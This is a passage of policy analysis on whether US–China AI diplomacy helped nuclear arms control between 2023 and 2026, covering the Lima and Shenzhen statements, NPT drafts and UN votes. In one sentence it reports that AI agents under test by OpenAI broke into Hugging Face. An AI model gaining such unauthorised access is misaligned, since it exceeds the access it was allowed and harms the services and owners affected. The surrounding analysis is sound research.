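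Formal institutions had a more mixed record. The first working group depended on instructions from both capitals and stopped mattering when Trump withdrew them. Treaties were harder to abandon. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement until three years after it took effect, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Because Obama and Xi had helped bring the agreement into force quickly, Trump's first withdrawal became final only on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. The United States rejoined under Biden in February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

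The Kigali Amendment was even more durable. China accepted it in 2021, and the US Senate approved it with votes from both parties in September 2022, during Beijing's suspension of climate talks. American chemical companies supported it because they sold the replacements for HFCs. By then, neither government had to trust the other much, since each was carrying out a treaty that served its own industries or reputation.

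Elections did the most damage to the partnership, and they also affected what each side could credibly promise. China's promises had the approval of a leadership that is still in power, whereas Obama's depended heavily on rules for power stations that the Supreme Court blocked in February 2016. At Antalya, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari recalled that her party had told other countries after Trump's first term that it would not happen again (Business Standard, *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*). In Kydd's terms, a costly concession can show that a president is trustworthy, but not whether the next one will be. Xi has now seen Trump abandon the climate promises of both Obama and Biden, which gives him a reason to discount American promises on other subjects, including AI.

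## US–China talks on AI and nuclear weapons, 2023–2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials met once to discuss nuclear arms control and at least twice to discuss AI. Their presidents also reached one understanding on both subjects, a 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. If AI talks help with other catastrophic risks, some of the clearest evidence should come from these three years.

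| Date and place | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023, Washington | – | Officials hold arms control talks |
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agree to start AI talks | – |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Officials hold AI talks | – |
| 17 July 2024, Beijing | – | China suspends arms control talks |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi support human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same statement |
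| 30 October 2025, Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi discuss chip sales, not AI safety | Trump says he wants China in arms control talks |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to resume AI talks | Trump says he discussed arms control |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | The governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel | – |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi reach an unwritten understanding on military AI | Trump, Xi and Putin promise a dialogue on nuclear risk |

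### Arms control came first

On 6 November 2023, Mallory Stewart, the State Department official in charge of arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. It was the first such meeting in several years. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal and to agree on practical steps to reduce the risk of war. Nine days later, in Woodside, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI and to restore contacts between their militaries.

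The AI talks can't have caused the arms control meeting, because the meeting came first. Both countries had joined the Bletchley declaration on AI a few days earlier, but they had already arranged the meeting when Wang Yi visited Washington in October. More plausibly, the talks and the meeting had a common cause, since the two governments were repairing relations after the balloon dispute and wanted results to announce around the Woodside summit.

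The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement.

The idea of keeping humans, rather than AI, in control of nuclear decisions came from nuclear diplomacy, before Washington and Beijing had held any AI talks. In June 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed in a speech on arms control that the five recognised nuclear powers keep a "human-in-the-loop" in nuclear command. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, a State Department arms control official, Paul Dean, said that the United States, Britain and France had promised to leave nuclear decisions to humans, and that he would welcome the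 same promise from China and Russia.

### China suspends one set of talks

On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round of arms control talks, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden's officials had wanted the talks more than Beijing did, so suspending them was a convenient way to punish Washington for the sales.

Contacts on AI continued. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in March, and the United States had co-sponsored a Chinese one on 1 July. Sullivan discussed AI when he visited Beijing in late August. The general state of relations can't easily explain why China closed one channel and left the other open.

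But the two channels differed less than it seems. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, had told Congress in May that Beijing had declined a second meeting and had not replied in substance to American proposals, so those talks had almost stopped before China suspended them. The AI channel stayed open in name, but officials never held a second round under Biden.

Some nuclear risk reduction continued. In September 2024, China tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific and gave the United States some advance notice, which the Pentagon welcomed. The test had little to do with AI, but the notice suggests that China would still take a useful precaution when it didn't have to present it as arms control.

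### The wording agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, at a Pacific summit in Peru, Biden and Xi pledged that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should consider the risks carefully and develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government published a closely matching sentence in its own summary of the meeting. The two governments issued no joint document, and neither president signed anything.

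The Lima wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. American policy since 2022 has been broader, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima wording omits informing and executing, so it leaves out most of the ways AI is likely to enter nuclear command and control.

AI could inform a launch decision by warning of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose an AI warning system gave one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack came once in a thousand years. Only one of the 101 alarms in a thousand years would be real. A president who knew this might wait for other evidence, but one who trusted the system might launch. In both cases, a human would have controlled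 the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

It also includes planning. Software could select the targets and draw up the three options from which a president would have a few minutes to choose. The president would still decide, but the choice would depend heavily on what the software had left out.

Carrying out a decision raises different problems. After a human orders an attack, an uncrewed submarine might travel for days and choose its own route to the target. A leader could also decide in peacetime that a computer should retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the government. Lawyers could argue that a human made that decision too, though years before anyone knew whether there would be a war. The statement doesn't specify which human must decide, or when.

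The talks have produced no verification measures. Each government could ask the other how it uses AI in nuclear command, but checking the answer would require access to some of its rival's most secret software. Even an inspection might prove little, because the inspected government could change the software afterward.

China has long kept its nuclear forces under tight central control, and its leaders have no obvious wish to hand that power to a machine. The Lima statement therefore probably required Beijing to give up little, so by Kydd's reasoning it should have raised American trust only slightly.

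### Whether Lima was carry-over

The Lima commitment on human control of nuclear weapons is still the best candidate from this period for a case where AI diplomacy helped cooperation on another risk. The United States wanted the commitment, but China had suspended the arms-control talks where diplomats would normally have discussed it. Presenting it as part of AI safety let China agree to something about nuclear weapons without reopening those talks. The White House opened the AI part of its summary by citing the two countries' "candid and constructive dialogue on AI", so American officials gave the dialogue some of the credit.

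The AI dialogue may have deserved less credit than it received for the sentence on nuclear weapons. Neither government has published a negotiating record, but Sullivan and Wang Yi usually handled summit preparations and had met several times since 2023. They could have discussed the sentence without the Geneva meeting, and American officials had drafted versions of it well before that meeting took place. The AI talks probably made the subject easier for China to accept, but there is little evidence that China would otherwise have refused.

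Little came of the statement. The Slovak newspaper Pravda, in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, described it as a first step on two subjects where the countries had struggled to make progress, but said it wasn't clear whether more talks would follow. China didn't resume the arms control talks. Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting, so Biden's officials had only two months left to build on the statement. Diplomats later argued over similar wording at the UN and in the NPT review.

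In December 2024, Congress used the annual defence act to declare that AI should not weaken the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. This went further than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima because it also covered carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. But congressional committees had worked on the act for months before the two leaders met, so their statement is unlikely to have prompted the declaration.

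### The gap of 2025

During Trump's first year back in office, the two governments held no official talks on AI safety or nuclear arms control and mostly fought over trade. When Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, they talked for an hour and 40 minutes about tariffs, fentanyl, soybeans, rare earths and computer chips, according to The Independent's *Trade takeaways from Trump's meeting with Chinese leader Xi*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the resulting economic deal lists lower American tariffs and an end to Chinese investigations of American semiconductor companies.

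Nuclear relations were getting worse at the same time. On the flight home, Trump confirmed that he had ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing, but he didn't explain exactly what he was responding to. He also said he was discussing arms control with Russia and would like China to join, as Radio Znad Wilii reported in *Trump ogłosił porozumienie z Chinami w sprawie metali ziem rzadkich*. So the trade truce began without matching progress on nuclear weapons or AI. If better relations did cause the later talks on both, the effect took at least seven months.

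### Beijing and the meaning of strategic stability

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Trump Wraps China Visit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, reported Bessent as saying that the two governments had agreed to resume AI talks and would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state groups. The council also cited a Reuters report that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's second most powerful chip to ten Chinese companies.

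Trump and Xi agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means neither side has a strong reason to strike first with nuclear weapons or race to build more. A reader who knows only this meaning might take the phrase as evidence of nuclear progress.

Beijing used "strategic stability" in a much wider sense than nuclear strategists do. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that Wang Yi's version included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", a phrase that covers Taiwan. Washington wanted to make competition manageable enough to bring economic and political benefits. The two governments had applied a nuclear term to their whole relationship without agreeing on anything about their arsenals.

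Days later, Xi received Putin in Beijing, and the two called American nuclear policy irresponsible (Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026)). They also announced plans to cooperate on AI. Any goodwill from Xi's agreement with Trump on AI evidently didn't soften what he would sign with Russia about nuclear weapons.

### A dialogue run by economic officials

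The new AI talks began on 20 September 2026, when Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met and agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent said they would then discuss which dangers mattered most, and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as examples (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

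After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed on the incident channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

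Recent accidents had given both governments a reason to want such a channel. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Triolo told VOA that such unauthorised access would be a likely reason to notify the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested notifying it of incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These dangers are enough to explain why the governments wanted the channel, even without any improvement in nuclear diplomacy.

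Washington also set limits on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That wouldn't rule out a private conversation with Beijing about AI in nuclear command, but it makes Washington less likely to take any resulting agreement to a wider forum, as Obama did with his climate agreements.

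The people in charge had changed completely since 2024.

| Talks | American lead | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control, November 2023 | Mallory Stewart, State Department | Sun Xiaobo, foreign ministry |
| AI, May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council, and Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, foreign ministry |
| AI, since September 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury | He Lifeng, vice-premier for economic policy |
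| Three-way nuclear dialogue | Not yet public | Not yet public |

Bessent leads for Washington because he manages relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury has experience of sanctions and trade, but it doesn't run nuclear forces or negotiate arms treaties. He Lifeng's work is also economic. In 2024, one of the two American leads came from the department that negotiates on nuclear weapons. The AI talks moved further from that department in 2026, which makes it harder for officials to apply what they learn to nuclear negotiations.

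The arrangement makes it easier to trade access to chips for cooperation on AI. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. Bessent therefore has some control over both AI cooperation and the chip access Beijing wants. He would need help from the State Department and the Pentagon to add missile notifications or warhead limits.

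In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reported. This resembles the language of nuclear risk reduction, though his subject was AI. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

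### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for a discussion that ran on into an unplanned lunch and kept Putin waiting (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The three presidents then met for more than an hour and issued a declaration with four points. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) gives them in this order:

1. The three countries will work to reform the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
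2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. The International Criminal Court and similar bodies must respect the immunity of state officials.
4. A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The declaration contains nothing about AI, health or climate, and its promise on petroleum is, if anything, unhelpful to climate policy. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, compared the three governments' published versions and found that they differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. China and the United States had therefore agreed on a single text about nuclear weapons that day, but not on one about AI.

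The promised dialogue is less than Trump wanted. China, which the Pentagon expects to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, still rejects talks on reducing the three arsenals. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, but the declaration includes neither. Wang Yi said the three governments would continue to coordinate at working level, The Korea Times reported.

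Xi's proposal for crisis communication resembles the AI incident channel he had approved eight weeks earlier and the memorandum on military crisis communications from the same summit, and either might have given him the idea. But Sullivan had suggested crisis channels among the five recognised nuclear powers in his 2023 speech, and hotlines between nuclear powers date back to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Because Chinese officials had so many other models, the proposal alone isn't evidence of carry-over from the AI channel, though it would be if they had copied that channel's procedures.

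### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI guardrails

Each side's later statements are the main source for what the two presidents agreed on AI in Shenzhen. Bessent, who was with Trump at the meeting with Xi, gave the most detailed account. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details about their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

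The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. China had used almost the same words about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so that language did not originate at the summit with Trump.

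| Account | What humans must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries |
| Bessent, Shenzhen, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Television interview |
| Chinese government, Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | Official account of the meeting |
| Trump, Shenzhen, 2026 | Unspecified | Press conference |

Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the Lima statement did, since a large conventional attack is also a major military action. But it is weaker in that a person can be "involved" without being in control, as when a soldier approves hundreds of machine recommendations without reading them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. He added that nobody has yet worked out enough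 concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war.

A nuclear launch would count as a major military action, so Bessent's version could include the Lima commitment. But the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't describe it as renewing that commitment. A written reference to Lima would have been easy to add and would have shown that the Trump administration accepts what Biden agreed to. Without one, Chinese officials may reasonably be unsure which promise now applies.

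In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead in AI, but he later changed his mind. KJZZ reports that technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These domestic problems probably explain the change better than any trust that officials had built in the AI dialogue, which had only begun in September.

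### Carry-over or coincidence

The order of events does not support any single view. Arms control talks came before AI talks in 2023, but AI talks came before the promise of a nuclear dialogue in 2026. Anyone who cites the 2026 order as evidence that AI talks lead to cooperation on other risks would also have to explain the 2023 order. In both years, overall US–China relations improved before either development.

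The sceptical view is also hard to reconcile with 2024, when China suspended nuclear talks and then agreed to the Lima statement four months later. Relations were steady enough for a summit throughout. Beijing evidently chose between issues by weighing the drawbacks of each and whom it would please or punish, so its choices can't be explained by a single measure of how friendly the two governments were.

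Officials connected AI and nuclear weapons more clearly under Biden than under Trump. Sullivan and Dean wanted a commitment on AI to reduce nuclear risk, and the Lima statement mentioned both in one sentence. In 2026, Bessent reported progress on both but did not attribute either to the other. In the interview where he described the understanding on military AI, he also mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). Trump and Xi dealt with AI in a bilateral meeting but signed the nuclear declaration in a separate meeting with Putin. No AI dialogue with the United States explains why Putin agreed to the declaration.

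The Shenzhen promise seems to be only weak evidence that AI talks help nuclear diplomacy, because it might have been made anyway. Trump had wanted nuclear talks for years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had just expired. For example, an analyst might start with a 0.3 probability that AI talks help, and give the promise a 0.5 chance of being made if they do and a 0.4 chance if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the promise would then raise the analyst's probability only to about 0.35.

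A nuclear dialogue that used the AI channel's staff or procedures would be much stronger evidence that AI talks help. The chance of seeing one might be 0.1 if they help and 0.01 if they don't, so seeing one would raise the same analyst's probability that they help to about 0.81. All these numbers are invented, but they show why an unusual detail can be stronger evidence than a famous meeting of three presidents.

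There is little sign that AI crowded out nuclear weapons in these talks. The two governments neglected both subjects in 2025, and in Shenzhen the long meeting between Trump and Xi delayed the discussion with Putin but didn't prevent it. The obstacle was China's reluctance to accept limits, and removing AI from the agenda wouldn't have changed that.

Goodwill between the leaders did not reliably extend to disputes outside AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. China cited arms sales to Taiwan as its reason for suspending nuclear talks in 2024, and it could cite them again to suspend the new dialogue before it starts.

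Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business there is a set of tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The nuclear dialogue still has no date.

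## AI in the Non-Proliferation Treaty review and the P5 process

In a joint paper for the August 2022 NPT Review Conference, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. This was more than two years before Biden and Xi met in Lima. The pledge goes further than the Lima statement because, like American policy, it covers informing and executing a nuclear decision.

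China has therefore accepted part of what the three Western powers promised. Russia has made no similar pledge about AI, in Shenzhen or elsewhere. Under its published doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. This implies human control but leaves open how much he may rely on a computer's warning or advice.

A joint promise about AI by all five recognised nuclear powers would have been a small step for four of them. The five could have made it in the P5 process, or the treaty's parties could have written it into the final document of the 2026 review conference. Neither group did, but the conference's successive drafts show what happened to such a promise once it became part of nuclear diplomacy.

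### How the five nuclear powers talk

The P5 process began in London in 2009. It has no treaty, secretariat or voting rules. One of the five countries chairs it for about a year, calls meetings of officials and experts, and proposes subjects. The United States took over after the 2022 review conference, followed by Russia in 2023, China in 2024 and Britain in 2025. Any of the five can block a joint statement.

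The P5 regularly discuss nuclear doctrine, meaning when and why each country might use its weapons. American officials hosted a meeting on doctrine and risk reduction in Cairo in June 2023, the same month that Jake Sullivan proposed that all five keep a human in the loop. Chinese officials held one on doctrine in Dubai in December 2024, a few weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima. No joint commitment on AI followed either meeting.

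The P5 has reached modest agreements before. Its leaders issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war in January 2022, and the group has published a glossary of nuclear terms that took several years to negotiate. A shared definition of "human control" would be a similar project, and could settle whether the phrase covers early warning and the choice of targets or only the final order.

By 2026 the five were arguing about whether to hold serious talks at all. The United States had proposed multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability. China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the review conference that the proposal was an attempt to shift American responsibilities onto others and that China had "no interest" in it, the Arms Control Association reported. On 21 May, the United States, France and Britain again urged all five to join such talks. Their joint statement dealt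 with transparency, risk reduction and the monitoring of nuclear tests, according to the association, and apparently didn't repeat the three governments' 2022 pledge.

### How a review conference agrees on a text

During the four weeks of a review conference, delegates hold a general debate, divide the treaty's subjects among three main committees, and then negotiate a single document. Under the rules, they must seek consensus on matters of substance and may decide by a two-thirds vote only after every effort to reach it has failed. They have never voted on a final document, probably because nuclear powers could easily ignore a text they had voted against.

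Consensus requires only that nobody formally objects. The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy" (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Nobody had come forward to chair the usual drafting committee, so Viet negotiated the text with all the delegations together, as he explained on the morning of 18 May (United Nations transcript, 2026).

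The work was slow. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon's session, covers almost three and a half hours of bargaining. Several countries wanted a paragraph on the benefits of nuclear technology to include the words "in conformity with all the provisions of the Treaty". Russia replied that this would reinterpret the treaty, and that anyone who wanted such additions would have to revise the treaty. The conference had four days left when the delegates reached the sixth operative paragraph, and Viet reminded them that 85 more remained.

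A long text is also more likely to contain something that one government can't accept. If each paragraph independently had a 99% chance of satisfying everyone, a document of 112 paragraphs would have a 32% chance of succeeding, and one of 52 paragraphs would have a 59% chance. In practice the paragraphs aren't independent, since a government may accept one it dislikes in return for another it wants. But a conference president who is running out of time still has good reason to delete anything contested.

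New subjects are especially vulnerable because they lack previously agreed wording. In the transcript, Japan, Brazil and the Arab Group repeatedly defend their preferred wording by pointing out that the parties agreed to it in 2000 or 2010. Supporters of human control couldn't do this, because the parties haven't adopted a substantive final document since 2010, when hardly anyone was discussing AI in nuclear command. A sentence on human control adopted in 2026 could have been valuable, because delegates would have quoted it at later conferences.

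### How AI entered the review

The treaty's parties were already discussing emerging technologies by 2022. That year's failed draft called for more regular dialogue about how these technologies affect nuclear risks, according to *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026). Three preparatory sessions followed. After the 2023 session, Iran and a few other countries objected even to listing the chair's summary among the meeting's official papers.

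The 2024 summary was issued as a working paper, though its chair stressed that nobody had agreed to its wording. Its main passage on AI is a single sentence recording that some parties supported further work by the nuclear powers on reducing risk, including work on the potential of AI and offensive cyber capabilities to "multiply nuclear risks" (NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024)). Such summaries use "some", "many" or simply "States parties" to show how widely a view was held, so AI was still a minority interest. By contrast, "many" parties wanted the nuclear powers to do more to eliminate their weapons.

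At the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command could cause "catastrophic escalation", Brazil said it made the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and Kazakhstan worried about miscalculation. Schiff and Ashtakala, who work at an American research institute, thought this debate was too narrow. They noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, already uses machine learning to search public information and process large amounts of data. Only a few delegations had tried to discuss such uses, including members of the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states. The session ended without recommendations for the conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

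Preparing delegates to discuss AI took up little of their time. In February 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute held a 90-minute online briefing on what AI could mean for disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear power (UNIDIR, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, 2026). During the conference, Princeton researchers presented their work on emerging technologies at a side event between the morning and afternoon meetings. If AI crowded out disarmament in the NPT review, it must have done so in the negotiations.

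### The drafts of May 2026

Viet circulated a first draft unusually early and then revised it four times. The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons and to measures to reduce dangers from emerging technologies, such as interference with command systems and the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces. The 17 May revision still contained strong language on AI, with a call for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control".

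Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared the revisions of 17 and 21 May and found that Viet had replaced this passage with a brief reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The final draft of 22 May kept the milder wording.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Full maintenance "at all times" | Nothing |
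| Emerging technologies | Measures to reduce the dangers | Discussions of risks and benefits |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Specific steps, including lower alert levels | Voluntary measures |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Mentioned | Nothing |
| A successor to New START | Mentioned | Nothing |
| Humanitarian consequences | Of "any use" of nuclear weapons | Of "nuclear war" |
| Iran | Several findings about its nuclear programme, and attacks on its facilities | One disputed paragraph |

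The AI passage disappeared when Viet cut the draft from 112 paragraphs to 52 between 17 and 21 May, merging some and deleting others. He also removed references to New START that displeased Washington and a passage on civilian nuclear facilities in Ukraine that displeased Moscow. The shorter draft weakened most of the obligations proposed for the nuclear powers. Governments were also objecting to limits on alert levels, nuclear testing and the growth of arsenals, so the loss of the AI passage does not by itself show that they had a special objection to it.

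Broad support could still keep a disputed passage in the text. The United States tried to remove language in favour of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the Arms Control Association credits the large majority who support the treaty with keeping it in. That treaty dates from 1996 and has a worldwide monitoring system, whereas no treaty or earlier final document supported the language on human control.

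### Who opposed human control

*The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary by Sethi and Samudra (2026), describes support for a passage on human control as "unusually broad". Supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, as well as Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia said that nobody could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the passage was unnecessary, and Viet removed it.

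Sethi and Samudra name no opponent other than Russia. Russia may well have been the only one, since the three Western powers had made a broader promise in 2022 and China had accepted a narrower one in Lima. But Sethi and Samudra's account is second-hand, and delegates could also raise objections with Viet privately. Elbahtimy thought the deletion would ease the concerns of "states" reluctant to accept limits on military AI, but did not say which states.

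Even if only Russia objected aloud, other countries may also have been pleased by the result. When one objection is enough, other governments can stay silent and avoid the blame. The Arms Control Association found that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove commitments to specific action. The United States had also voted against a UN resolution on the same subject six months earlier. Washington might have accepted the sentence if Russia had, but Russia's objection left that untested.

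The deletion of the human-control passage counts against the idea that AI talks between two powers help wider nuclear diplomacy. Trump and Xi agreed that same month to resume their AI dialogue, but this gave Russia no reason to change its mind. Published accounts of the conference don't mention any joint effort by American and Chinese diplomats to keep the passage.

### Why the conference failed

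The dispute over Iran began on the first morning, when the United States, at war with Iran since 28 February, objected to Iran's election as a conference vice-president, a largely ceremonial post. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a record kept by disarmament campaigners, reports that the American delegation wanted to force a vote, which could have stopped the conference before it started. Other countries persuaded the Americans to dissociate themselves from the election instead.

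The transcript of 18 May records almost the whole disagreement. Britain wanted the text to recall the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Russia replied that only 19 of the board's 35 members had voted for it, and proposed condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites instead. Iran refused any reference to its programme. Canada said the existing paragraph was already close to the least it could accept.

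The final draft would have had the parties declare that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected that language and wanted the text to condemn the attacks. Iran may not have been the only obstacle, since Viet mentioned difficulties in more than one section, but he called it a very important one. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the final draft.

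AI did not cause the failure, because Viet had removed the language on human control by 21 May and the conference still failed on 22 May. Concessions on AI couldn't make up for the lack of one on Iran. For example, if the paragraph on Iran had a 10% chance of satisfying everyone, and a sentence on human control had an independent 50% chance, a document with both would have had at most a 5% chance. Removing the sentence on human control could have raised this only to 10%.

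Even if the parties had agreed on an AI passage, it would have been lost, because they treated the document as a package. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the proposal and China said that the parties couldn't select one part of the package. Requiring consensus on the document had the same effect as linking separate agreements so that they all pass or all fail.

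Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them. Following this advice might well have produced an outcome document in 2026. But France argued on 18 May that the treaty's credibility depended on addressing Iran explicitly. Some parties would have considered a document worthless if it included an agreement on AI but left out the most disputed nuclear programme among the treaty's members.

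Governments also disagreed about whether wider relations between states had doomed the meeting. China's delegate said afterwards that multilateral arms control "is not operating in a vacuum", which is close to the sceptical view that relations between states decide everything. Brazil had said in the general debate that there was no such thing as "geopolitical determinism". Earlier conferences partly support both views. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from an Indian defence institute, describes how the conference succeeded in 1975, when the superpowers were cooperating, and failed in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But in 1985, when superpower relations were only starting to recover, the parties adopted a document by recording that some of them disagreed about a test ban.

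The parties also came close to success in 2026. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) credits Viet's early draft and calm manner with bringing them "remarkably close to an agreement". That would be hard to explain if poor relations had settled the result in advance.

### The General Assembly vote

Supporters of human control had already brought the issue to a vote at the United Nations. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and that both the United States and Russia voted against it. Every UN member sits on the committee, so its votes are a good guide to those of the full Assembly. Klare thought the Assembly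 was almost certain to approve the text.

Mexico led the effort. The non-binding resolution encourages governments to study the dangers together and calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons.

On the same day, the committee voted on a broader resolution about military AI.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
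|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 115 | 8 | 44 | 26 |

Support fell by 51 votes when the subject was nuclear weapons. Most of the difference was in abstentions, which suggests that many governments were happy to discuss military AI but preferred not to take sides against the nuclear powers. Agreement on AI did not carry over to the nuclear question, which instead made agreement on AI harder.

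The P5 were divided on the broader resolution. Russia and the United States voted against it, joined only by Burundi, Israel and North Korea, while Britain, France and China did not. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. The change of president since then explains its reversal better than anything that happened in AI or nuclear negotiations. The new president wanted to win what he called a race for global dominance in AI, whereas the American military had not become much more dependent on AI in a year.

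### Why governments reject a promise they have already made

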